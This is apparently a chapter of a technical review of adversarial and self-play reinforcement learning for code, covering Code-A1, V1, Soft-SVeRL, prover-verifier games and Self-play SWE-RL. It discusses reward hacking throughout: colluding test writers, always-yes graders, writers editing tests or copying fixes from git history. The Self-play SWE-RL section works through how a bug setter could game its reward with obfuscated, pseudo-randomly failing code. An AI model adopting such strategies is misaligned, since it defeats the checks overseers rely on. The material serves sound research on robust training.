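Code-A1 has the best average at every model size, but its lead over both alternatives is small, only about a third of a percentage point at 7 billion parameters. The paper gives one score per setting with no margin of error, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

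The fixed tests may also be weaker than their description suggests. Wang and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but KodCode's developers call it a "synthetic dataset" in the title of their paper. Matching these tests doesn't show that Code-A1 can match tests carefully written by people.

The self-play baseline can't confirm the collusion claim, because Wang and colleagues did not let that model see the code when it wrote tests. They did this to prevent reward hacking, so they assumed the problem existed instead of measuring it. Their project page reports no such measurement either. Their appendix on limitations covers the need for reference solutions, the restricted test format and the focus on short Python functions, but doesn't mention that collusion was never tested.

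Unlike the baseline, Code-A1 uses separate models for code and tests and shows the code to the test model. A further experiment with the smallest model partly separates the effects of these two changes by keeping the models separate but hiding the code from the test model.

| Set-up, 1.5 billion parameters | Tests written without sight of the code | Tests written with sight of the code |
|---|---|---|
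| One model | 55.88 | Not tried |
| Two models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

Two models did slightly worse than one when the test model could not see the code. The benefit came from letting the test model read the programs. The missing experiment, training a single model that sees its own code, would show whether separate models are needed to get that benefit. If the single model's tests became easier as training went on, that would support the claim of self-collusion. If it scored close to 56.95, the second model would be unnecessary.

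### Which parts of Code-A1 matter

Several other experiments used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The test score in the next table is the percentage of tests that are correct multiplied by the percentage of planted faults that the tests catch.

| Version | HumanEval+ | Average for code | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 72.69 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Test model doesn't see the code | 68.66 | 55.00 | 5.59 |
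| No Mistake Book | 69.66 | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Test model doesn't predict outputs | 70.69 | 56.59 | 2.43 |

Removing the Mistake Book hurt the code model more than the test model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the code model was forgetting how to avoid old faults. That is plausible, although the MBPP+ score rose slightly, from 63.33 to 63.94.

When the test model no longer had to predict outputs, its ability to write complete tests collapsed, but the code model lost only 0.36 points on average. The reference solution provides the right outputs, so the test model helps the code model mainly by supplying good inputs, as Hillis's parasites did.

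Setting the weight a to 0 removed the reward for validity, and training became erratic and the test score fell to 3.94. Setting it to 1 removed the reward for difficulty, and the test model settled on trivial tests that inflated the code model's reward. The models were separate throughout, so self-collusion can't explain the trivial tests. They came from a single learner gaming its reward, as expected from the algebra. This is the only drift towards trivial tests that the paper demonstrates.

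The results for test writing also fit poorly with the idea that black-box training produces generic tests. Here are the scores on a separate benchmark, at the largest of its three sampling budgets:

| Model size | Right tests, self-play | Right tests, Code-A1 | Planted faults caught, self-play | Planted faults caught, Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.4% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
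| 3 billion | 29.6% | 30.9% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| 7 billion | 35.1% | 37.2% | 55.6% | 53.1% |

Code-A1's tests were right more often, but the self-play model's tests caught more faults at every model size. The comparison isn't quite even, because only valid tests count towards the faults caught. At the smallest budget, Code-A1 also caught more at two of the three sizes. Still, if black-box training left a model unable to find subtle faults, we would expect Code-A1 to catch clearly more of them here.

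In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used tests from the finished test model as a fixed suite to train a new 1.5-billion-parameter code model. It averaged 56.75, compared with 56.95 for full Code-A1 and 56.23 for a model trained on the dataset's tests. This suggests that most of the small gain came from better tests, and that little of it depended on the two models adapting to each other during training.

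### What a reference solution can get wrong

The reference solution prevents the two models from agreeing on a wrong answer, but it can also cause correct programs to fail. For example, the threeSum task doesn't say in what order to list the sets of three numbers. The tests compare the program's whole answer with the reference solution's, so a correct program that lists the sets in a different order fails.

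Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* that a check against a reference assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the test ignores incidental behaviour. In an adversarial system, the second assumption may fail because the test model earns reward for any difference between the program and the reference solution. The model could learn to look for harmless differences in ordering instead of faults, or to use inputs that the task rules out, provided the reference solution runs on them without an error. Either habit would raise the test model's reward and so look like progress.

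The threeSum example shows no sign of this, since seven of the eight tests written after training have only one set of numbers in the answer. But the developers chose this single example, and they don't report how often the trained test model rejected correct programs.

### UTRL: two models that take turns

Lee, Hwang and Lee had already trained separate code and test models against each other in UTRL (*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their test model sees only the task description. The models also train in turns, first the test model against a fixed code model, then the code model against the fixed test model. Like Code-A1, UTRL uses a reference solution to determine the correct test outputs, but it discards tests with wrong outputs instead of correcting them.

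The reward for a set of tests has two parts. The first is the share of the code model's programs that fail at least one valid test. If four out of six programs fail, this part is 0.667. The second is the number of valid tests divided by the number of tests written or a required minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum prevents a model from getting full credit for validity by writing a single trivial test. If the minimum is ten, that test earns 0.1 instead of 1. The code model's reward is the share of valid tests that its code passes.

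Lee and colleagues trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on 15,249 competitive programming tasks. The trained code model solved 15.3% of held-out tasks, nearly as many as the 15.9% solved by a model trained on the dataset's own tests. A model trained on tests written by GPT-4o solved less than 12%. This is stronger evidence for learned tests than Code-A1's comparison, because the dataset's tests are numerous and rigorously verified.

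Because the models take turns in UTRL, its results also show especially clearly how long the contest stays productive. In the first round, the test model's rate of catching programs on the held-out tasks reached 0.626. The rate fell to 0.375 after the code model's turn, then rose to 0.447 when the test model was trained further. A third round brought no notable improvement.

There were still faults to find when the contest stopped. If about 15% of the code model's programs were right, about 85% were wrong, so a test model that caught 45% of all programs missed nearly half of the wrong ones. Each side also still won some contests, so this was not disengagement. Lee and colleagues believe a larger test model could keep improving for more rounds, but they did not test this in the adversarial runs.

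### ATGEN: an opponent that doesn't learn

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer, which is given a faulty program and must write a test that exposes the fault. The faulty programs come from GPT-4o-mini, which does not change during training. Once the test writer can expose the fault in a program, the system samples new programs and looks for one that passes the latest test but fails a set of human-written tests. If it finds one, it gives the test writer that program next.

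Collusion is impossible in this design because GPT-4o-mini receives no reward. The contest becomes harder as the test writer improves, but only through the selection of programs. Two checks anchor the contest: a reference solution checks the test's expected output, and human-written tests confirm that the program is faulty.

Li and colleagues also trained the test writer on an unchanging set of faulty programs, which shows how much the harder opponents contributed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

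| Training | Tests with the right output | Tests that are right and expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| Unchanging faulty programs | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| Harder programs when the current one is beaten | 74.42% | 36.99% |
| New programs every time | 74.97% | 34.57% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Harder opponents added at most 3.4 points, and they became difficult to find. The system found a suitable program in 17.1% of cases with up to ten attempts, and in only 23.7% with up to thirty.

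Asking GPT-4o-mini to write subtly faulty programs was cheaper but worked less well. In one comparison, 32.71% of tests exposed a fault after training on deliberate faults, compared with 36.22% after training on naturally occurring ones. The deliberate faults also did worse than the unchanging set of programs in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that such faults are unlike the mistakes models normally make.

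ATGEN also shows a trade-off between predicting outputs and finding faults. When the reward favoured any input that broke the program, 62.56% of inputs did so, but the model predicted the right output only 44.67% of the time. When the reward required both, 67.72% of outputs were right, but only 47.53% of inputs broke the program. About 30% of tests succeeded at both under either reward. Inputs that expose faults tend to be unusual, which makes the right output harder to work out.

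Code-A1 keeps such inputs and uses the reference solution to correct their outputs. This helps the code model during training, but no reference solution is available when someone later uses the test model on a new task.

### One model that sees its own code

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment missing from Code-A1. Its system, TCS, uses a single model for both roles and lets it read its own programs when it writes tests. However, only tests from the dataset determine the code role's reward, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests. The model's own tests train the test role and later help choose among finished programs.

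Training has two stages. In the first, a test earns reward if it isn't copied from the task description and the reference solution passes it. Xu and colleagues point out that this reward can encourage trivial tests, so in the second stage a test must also make a wrong program fail. Starting with the second stage didn't work for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which almost never wrote such a test and so received almost no reward for a long time. The system therefore switches stages only when about 75% of tests agree with the reference solution.

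A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way went from solving 14.36% of held-out competitive programming tasks to 24.09%. When it wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one, it solved 35.35%, compared with 31.11% when a separate reward model chose. With the smaller model, training both roles together produced better code than training on code alone for the same number of steps.

These results show that a model can learn to write useful tests for code it has written and can read. They don't rule out the self-collusion that Wang and colleagues describe, because TCS removes the reward that would encourage it. The price is that the code role's tests never get harder, whereas the four designs otherwise rely on much the same anchor:

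| System | What training changes | Does the test writer see the code? | What determines the code writer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Two models, in the same step | Yes | Learned tests, corrected by a reference solution |
| UTRL | Two models, in turns | No | Learned tests, filtered by a reference solution |
| ATGEN | The test writer only | Yes | Nothing, as the code writer is fixed |
| TCS | One model in two roles | Yes | Fixed tests from the dataset |

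## Language models as graders: V1, Soft-SVeRL and a reward model that failed

Running a test shows what a program does on one input. A language model can instead grade a program by reading it, without an input, an expected output or a reference solution, so it can grade code that has no tests. But the grade is based on patterns the model learned from other text, and may not match what the program does when it runs.

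### A reward model that never changed

VeRPO (January 2026) is a method for turning the results of individual tests into more detailed rewards. To compare it with a learned grader, Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Binary*, 2026) also trained a model on scores from AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model, which is a language model that scores the quality of each answer. AceCodeRM-7B had been trained on many pairs of programs, with the better one in each pair labelled, and it stayed fixed during the run.

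The writer, Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 7,400 competitive programming problems. When it had one attempt per problem, training on the reward model's scores finished normally, but the results were about 0.9 percentage points worse on average than with training on pass-or-fail test results. In a second set-up, the writer had up to four attempts, saw the test results after each, and received a score for every attempt. Here the run that used the reward model did about as well as the others at first but never clearly improved, and its pass rate collapsed after about 190 steps. The runs with rewards from tests remained stable.

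Wang and colleagues (a different group from those behind CURE and Code-A1) attribute the failure to programs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose correct programs in its training pairs usually handled an empty list separately. The reward model might then give credit for such a branch even when the main calculation is wrong. This does little harm while the writer produces programs like those in the training pairs. But training favours whatever raises the score, so the writer can learn to add the branch everywhere, and the branch is then no longer a sign of correctness. The reward model is fixed, so it keeps giving credit for the branch.

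The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The published curve shows the pass rate, but a test would also need the reward model's scores. If the scores rose as the pass rate fell, the writer was exploiting them, but if both fell, something else went wrong. Rewarding every attempt probably didn't cause the collapse by itself, since VeRPO does the same with test results. All the runs also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which might have kept the programs closer to those the reward model was trained on.

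### V1: comparing programs instead of scoring them

If a fixed grader fails because the writer's programs change during training, the grader could learn from the latest ones. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to both write and grade programs. When grading, the model reads two of its own programs and scores each from 1 to 10.

V1 compares programs in pairs because models are poor at scoring them one at a time. On one problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 programs 10 out of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct. It then chose a program that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose a faster, correct one.

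V1 chooses among many programs by running a tournament. Every program gets a minimum number of comparisons, and later rounds match programs with similar results. Clear wins count for more than narrow ones because V1 weights each comparison by the difference in scores divided by nine, with a small minimum weight. A program that wins one comparison 9 to 1 and loses another 6 to 5 has a weighted win rate of 0.89, although it won only half its comparisons.

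Choosing among answers with a tournament of comparisons, rather than individual scores, helps even without further training. On CodeContests, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B submitted a correct program for 73.3% of problems with the tournament and 66.1% with individual scores. For each bug from a set of real software projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes and chose one without running any code. It resolved 33.3% of the bugs with comparisons, 28.3% with individual scores, and 26.3% by always submitting the first fix.

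### How V1 rewards the two roles

During training, human-checked or otherwise verified tests determine both rewards. A program earns 1 if it passes all of its tests and 0 otherwise. The grader's opinion has no effect on this reward. For the grading role, Singh and colleagues convert each score to a number v between 0 and 1 and compare it with y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

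reward for one score = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

The reward for a comparison is the average over its two programs. Training maximises the writing reward plus a weighted grading reward.

Singh and colleagues warn that in a simple version of this scheme, the two roles can "collude to maximize reward" without getting better at either job. They describe two ways this can happen and add a rule against each.

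### The safe bet

The grader can give every program a score near 0.5, a failure called the safe bet collapse. The cut-off at 0.2 in the formula is meant to prevent this. The table shows the reward for a score with and without the cut-off.

| Score v | Correct program, no cut-off | Wrong program, no cut-off | Correct program, with cut-off | Wrong program, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
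| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the cut-off, the grader can always earn 0.5 by giving a score of 0.5. The cut-off reduces the reward for a middling score to zero, so even picking 0 or 1 at random does better on average.

But the formula gives less reason to hedge than this suggests. Without the cut-off, if the grader thinks a program is correct with probability q, a score of v earns (1 − q) + (2q − 1)v on average. This is linear in v, so the best score is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when it is below. A score in between does equally well only when q is exactly one half.

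Hedging does increase the reward for a grader that is confident and usually wrong. Suppose 30% of programs are correct and the grader gives every program a score of 1. Its average reward is 0.3, which rises to 0.5 if it lowers every score to 0.5. Rejecting every program would raise the reward to 0.7, but a model that changes gradually has to pass through intermediate scores first, and it could get stuck there if its scores stopped varying.

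### The empty solution loop

The other collapse starts when the grader compares two wrong programs. An empty program is easier to recognize as wrong than one with a subtle mistake. If the writer submits empty programs, the grader can give both 0 and earn the full reward. Singh and colleagues say the writer may then get worse to make grading easier.

The writer gains nothing directly from submitting an empty program, because it fails the tests. There can be a benefit only when the two roles' rewards are added together. Suppose the writer's real attempts at a hard task pass 10% of the time and the grader earns 0.6 for judging them. With equal weights, the two rewards add up to 0.7. Empty programs raise the total to 1, all of it from grading.

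As with the self-collusion claim about Code-A1, this can cause a collapse only if what the model learns in one role carries over to the other. Carryover from grading can have the most effect on hard tasks, because when every attempt fails, the tests give the writer nothing to learn from, but training on grading still changes the weights.

V1 therefore trains the grader only on pairs with at least one correct program, so there is no grading reward if every program is empty. An empty program paired with a correct one is still easy to judge, so a weaker incentive to write empty programs remains.

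It also makes approval a better guess. If the grader gives every program a score of 1, it earns 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1 on a pair of correct programs. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, it averages 0.75. Accurate grading earns 1, so the grader still gains by learning, but if it can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones, it now does best by approving everything.

### What V1 shows about the collapses

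Singh and colleagues describe both collapses but give no curve or score for either. They have better evidence for the cut-off, reporting that code writing collapsed in practice when they left it out of a version that scores programs individually. This is a somewhat different failure from the one they describe, which is a useless grader. Since tests set the writer's reward, the damage presumably reached the writer through the shared weights. For the empty solution loop, they say only that the writer "may collapse".

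The results with both rules in place are good. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps. The next table compares V1 with the same joint training using individual scores and with training on code alone. The figures are gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain over individual scores, choosing among 16 programs | Gain over training on code alone, one attempt |
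|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The last column is more surprising, because V1 wrote only half as many programs in training. Code-only training used all eight responses per problem to write programs, while V1 used four to write programs and four to compare them. Learning to compare programs apparently helped the model write them.

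The grader also did better when it learned from the writer's current programs than when it learned from programs the model wrote before training. This supports updating the grader as the writer changes. But Singh and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on validation problems, so the results don't show whether the two rules would prevent a collapse in a longer run.

### Soft-SVeRL: when the grader sets the reward

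V1 can limit the damage from a bad grader because tests still determine the writer's reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) removes that protection. It is designed for tasks that tests can only partly check, and its experiments use written instructions instead of code. For example, a response might have to mention Paris, contain three bullet points and avoid the word "travel".

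Another language model turns each instruction into a checklist beforehand. A grader then answers Yes or No for every item, and the reward depends on the share of items that pass. A response that meets two of three requirements gets partial credit.

GPT-OSS-20B graded single checklist items more accurately than whole responses. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones, so Youden's index J, the measure of grader quality introduced earlier, was 0.14. For single checklist items, the figures were 87.3% and 71.7%, so J was 0.59. Some of this advantage disappears when a response has to pass every item. With three items and independent errors, the grader would accept a fully correct response 67% of the time and a response with one fault 22% of the time, which still gives a J of 0.45.

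Dash and colleagues first used separate, fixed graders. They trained Cohere's Command R7B and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. They then had the model grade itself.

### Always yes

A model that sets its own reward can raise it in two ways. If R is the reward and π is the probability of a response, the gradient, which is the direction that increases the average reward fastest, has two parts:

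gradient = average of (R × gradient of log π) + average of (gradient of R)

The first part makes well-graded responses more likely, and the second raises the grades of responses the model already gives. With a fixed grader, there is no second part, because training can't change R. But when the same weights write and grade the responses, training can raise the reward through either part. If a model approves 60% of checklist items, learning to approve all of them raises its reward from 0.6 to 1 without improving its responses.

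Dash and colleagues call the outcome always-yes collapse. In their tests of simple self-grading, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. IFEval scores come from rules, so the grader's leniency could not inflate them.

Once every response gets full marks, the model has nothing to learn from. That explains why it would stop improving, but not why it would lose nearly 19 points. The grader may have favoured bad responses for a while before it began approving everything, or training it to answer Yes may have damaged the model's writing through the shared weights.

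A comparison in the same paper helps separate two possible causes, shared blind spots and shared weights. Dash and colleagues point out that a model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it finds easiest to produce. A frozen copy of the starting model has the same blind spots, but training can't make it more lenient. With this copy as the grader, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. Shared blind spots were enough to prevent progress, but the collapse seems to have required shared weights. The runs had different lengths, so this is only suggestive.

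### Labelled examples and a penalty on approvals

Soft-SVeRL adds two kinds of training to keep the grader strict. The first uses checklist items with known answers, together with recent responses that the model has labelled itself. The model votes several times on each item and keeps only fairly clear results. With three votes, an item becomes a positive example if all three are Yes, and a negative example if at most one is Yes.

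The known answers are the only outside check here. The model's own labels keep its practice up to date, but if it consistently misreads a requirement, its votes will agree on the wrong label, which will then become training data, much as in Sol-Ver.

The other addition is a penalty on Yes votes for any response that fails at least one item. This directly opposes the drift towards approval, but it also penalises correct votes. If a response mentions Paris and has three bullet points but fails because it uses the word "travel", the penalty still applies to the two correct Yes votes. The penalty also stops applying once the grader approves everything, because the grader then finds no failed responses. Like reduced virulence in the evolutionary experiments, it has to work before the collapse is complete.

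| Training, 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Known answers, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Known answers, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Known answers and the model's own labels, three votes | 76.27% |
| Known answers and the model's own labels, eight votes | 77.02% |

Self-grading now improved the model, though by much less than a separate grader did. A weaker penalty worked better, which is expected if the penalty also discourages correct approvals. But these runs lasted only 100 steps, and the measured collapse took up to 400. The runs show that the remedies allow some early progress, but not that they prevent the collapse.

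### Preferring one's own work

A model may grade its own work too generously even before it is trained as a grader. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to approve their own answers even when those answers are wrong, which is one reason the researchers compare programs instead of scoring them one at a time.

This kind of bias would do the most harm where a grader compares the writer's programs with someone else's, because the grader could reject the better example that the writer needs to learn from. It matters less when the writer produced every program in the group, because GRPO cancels a bonus shared by all of them. GRPO doesn't cancel a stronger preference for the model's most typical programs, the kind of overconfidence that Dash and colleagues describe. With that preference, training would reinforce the writer's habits, whether good or bad.

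### Prover-verifier games

A grader that shares no weights with the writer can still learn. Before the systems above, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a grader on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted solutions that were correct and that people could check. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate but its working became hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at spotting mistakes.

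Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", which means correct and convincing, or "sneaky", which means wrong and convincing.

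The known answer to each problem determines the labels on the verifier's examples and affects the prover's reward. If the verifier scores a solution half a point above the average for its group, a helpful prover gets +0.5 if the solution is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover gets the reverse. Either prover gets −1 for any solution that scores below average.

Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the collection of past solutions changes. This collection works like the archives in evolutionary experiments.

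Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at checking its work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and their mistakes became subtler. People also seemed to find those mistakes harder to spot, but this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

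The contest worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, using a separate copy of the writer as the grader would not be enough.

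Even in the productive runs, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually became as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones in each round, and the researchers had to end the round there. The helpful prover's accuracy also dipped towards the end, possibly because the two provers were the same model with different instructions.

### A grader that counts only when the tests pass

A recent system for code combines a learning grader with tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model to tell the writer's output from a set of example solutions. The writer's reward is

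reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × probability that the output is an example

A wrong program gets no reward if the tests catch it, however convincing it looks to the grader. The grader matters most when the tests are weak. In one experiment, the writer had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution along with the test file, so it could pass by changing the tests. When its reward came from the tests alone, it cheated in more than 96% of cases. With the grader, it cheated in 1% of cases, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

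Cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the grader learned to recognise it as a mark of the writer's output. It helps to keep training the grader because a fixed reward model could not have learned this.

The method depends on good examples, but they don't have to be perfect, since 10% of those in this experiment cheated. Adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them worked much worse, because a cheating program could still get the points for passing. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

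## An agent that plants bugs and an agent that fixes them: Self-play SWE-RL

Most of the systems described so far train on tasks that people wrote. Self-play SWE-RL (Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Carnegie Mellon University, December 2025) also trains the model to make its own tasks. As the setter, the model plants a bug in a real software project and picks out the tests that expose it. As the fixer, the same model has to repair the bug.

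*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* reports that the model got better at fixing real bugs over 150 training steps. The paper also explains how a capable setter could cause the failure mentioned in the first section, in which the setter earns its highest reward while the fixer stops learning.

### What the setter submits

The setter starts with a copy of a project and the software needed to run it. Nobody tells it which tests the project has or how to run them. It explores with a command line and a text editor, then submits five files:

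- a script that runs a selection of the project's existing tests
- a list of the files that contain those tests
- a small program, the parser, that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a patch (a set of changes to files) that plants the bug
- a second patch that deletes or weakens some of the tests, to hide the bug

Real bugs often survive because no test catches them, and the second patch imitates this. The fixer receives that patch in reverse, with no description of the bug in words, and uses it to work out what to repair. For example, one test in Prophet, a forecasting library, fits a second model using starting values from a first. The setter's patch removed those starting values from the test. The reversed patch restored them, and the fixer had to make the code pass the restored test.

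The setter's instructions suggest planting bugs either by deleting substantial pieces of code or by looking through the project's git history and undoing past changes, such as old bug fixes. The project must still run in both cases.

When the fixer's attempt fails, the system can keep the changed code and use it as a new bug-fixing task. Wei and colleagues argue that these "higher-order" bugs look more like the mistakes programmers make than missing code does. They add only one failed repair to the original bug, because later ones would probably overlap with bugs they already have.

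### Safeguards against cheating

Either role could try to earn reward without doing its job. The system runs the first six checks below on every bug and rejects any bug that fails one. The last two safeguards apply to the fixer.

| Safeguard | Cheating it prevents |
|---|---|
| The listed test files must exist in the original project | The setter invents tests with arbitrary demands |
| The list must include every test file the setter weakens | A weakened test stays weak during grading |
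| A minimum number of tests must pass on the original code | The setter relies on tests that never worked |
| A minimum number of those tests must fail once the bug is in place | The setter passes off a harmless change as a bug |
| Some failing tests must pass after the weakening patch | The setter gives the fixer a request unrelated to the bug |
| Undoing the changes to any one file must make a failing test pass | The setter pads the bug with irrelevant changes to reach the required number of files |
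| The system restores the original test files before grading | The fixer edits the tests |
| The system deletes the git history before the fixer starts | The fixer copies the original code from the history |

Earlier sections gave examples of finished models cheating in the last two ways, and the effect on scores can be large. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after git history and most internet access were removed.

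The fixer could still game the tests it has to pass, because it sees them and could write code that recognises their inputs, as some models did in *ImpossibleBench*. Wei and colleagues say they did not observe this kind of overfitting, but they suggest hiding some of the tests in future versions.

Self-play SWE-RL bases training on the original project's human-written code and tests. As with any fixed test suite, a wrong repair can still pass if the selected tests don't catch the error.

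### The best difficulty for the setter

The fixer typically makes eight attempts at each bug and earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With s for the solve rate among those attempts, the setter earns:

- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if no attempt or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward from *Absolute Zero*. The fixer gets more reward on easy bugs and the setter gets more on hard ones, but the setter loses reward if the fixer never succeeds. Reduced virulence similarly discouraged testers from winning every contest.

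The setter's reward for a single bug is at most 0.775, which it gets when exactly one of the eight attempts succeeds. It can't reliably arrange this, because at best it can choose a bug that the fixer solves with some probability p. If p is very low, all eight attempts will often fail. Wei and colleagues estimate from a plot of the average reward that the best value of p is around 0.2. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a more exact value.

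The average of s is p, so 1 − 1.8s averages 1 − 1.8p. When every attempt succeeds, this formula already gives the right reward, −0.8. When every attempt fails, it gives 1 instead of −0.8, which is 1.8 too much. All eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the average reward for a valid bug is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest where its slope is zero, at (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, or p ≈ 0.26. The average reward there is about 0.37.

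| Fixer's true solve rate | Setter's average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.80 |
| 5% | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 36% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 75% | −0.35 |
| 100% | −0.80 |

The peak is broad, so the setter loses little reward by missing it slightly. With four attempts, the peak shifts to a solve rate of 37%, because a hard bug is more likely to look unsolvable. With sixteen, it shifts down to 17%. Changing the 0.8 penalty alters the height of the peak but not its position.

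### How the setter could win

Under this calculation, the setter can earn reward even if the fixer learns nothing. Suppose the setter could write a test that ignores the program and passes at random 26% of the time. Every repair attempt would then have a 26% chance of success, and the setter would average a reward of 0.37 indefinitely. Training would reinforce repairs that passed by chance.

Requiring tests to be deterministic, so that the same program always gets the same result, would not solve the problem. Running a test twice would expose one that passes programs at random, but a test can get its "random" number from the text of the program. For example, it could scramble the text into a number from 0 to 99 and pass the program if the number is below 26. An unchanged program would then always get the same result, but renaming one variable would give an unrelated result. The fixer's eight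 attempts nearly always differ somewhere, so about 26% of them would still pass. If the system also requires the original code to pass, the test can check for that code and always pass it.

Self-play SWE-RL blocks the simplest version of this because the setter can only use tests that already exist. But the setter also writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and in principle either could contain the same rule.

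Even without control over the grading, the setter could put the random failure in the project's code. It would then obfuscate the code so that it still ran but was impossible to follow, and the fixer could never find and remove the failure. The check on individual files makes this harder, since every changed file has to contribute to the bug, but a setter could plant a failure in each file it rewrote.

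In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that does best whatever the opponent does. The obfuscation strategy is not quite dominant, because the fixer could break the program completely, so that every attempt failed and the setter got −0.8. The fixer has no reason to do this, since its best response is to leave the code alone and keep its occasional successes. Wei and colleagues therefore call the strategy "not technically a dominant strategy, but still strong".

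They think such strategies would be hard to rule out in theory as long as the setter can write arbitrary code. They add that in practice, a setter that has no information about how its training works might never find these strategies, even if it were superintelligent.

### One narrow kind of difficulty

A setter with much less freedom could still hold the solve rate steady by varying only one thing. Wei and colleagues call such a setter a "tunnel-vision" challenger. Their example is long multiplication, where the setter only has to make the numbers longer as the fixer improves. They say the same strategy would work in *Absolute Zero*.

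The setter can also combine small tasks. For example, it might put several independent small bugs of one kind into a single task when the fixer repairs that kind 80% of the time.

| Success on one small bug | Bugs in the task | Chance of fixing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 26% |
| 90% | 13 | 25% |
| 95% | 26 | 26% |

The setter stays at its best solve rate throughout. The fixer becomes more reliable on this kind of bug at first, but it learns little about any other kind.

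Some experiments support the general point that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what it teaches. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares two rewards for a setter in self-play on coding tasks. One is 1 − s, for tasks the model sometimes solves. The other estimates whether training on a task would move the model's weights in the same direction as training on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

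Over three runs of each, the second reward led to average scores of 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the difficulty reward. The gain on mathematics is no larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on coding is clearer. The second reward also needed outside information, namely the 32 solved problems.

Most self-play systems of this kind penalise questions that resemble others in the same batch, but this may not be enough to keep the setter's questions varied. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a setter can avoid the penalty with questions that look different but still concentrate training on the same few underlying patterns. The paper's system compares questions across rounds and by the skills they require. It kept improving for five rounds, whereas an earlier system, R-Zero, collapsed.

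### Why limit the self-play

A setter that fully exploits the rules of its game with the fixer is useless for training. In chess and Go, by contrast, the rules define what it means to win, so exploiting them fully makes a player strong, and more self-play is generally better. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend stopping well before the setter reaches that point. The setter should stay close to the strategy in its original instructions, and its tasks should come from a large and varied collection of real code. Within those limits, it can still learn to pass the checks and judge difficulty.

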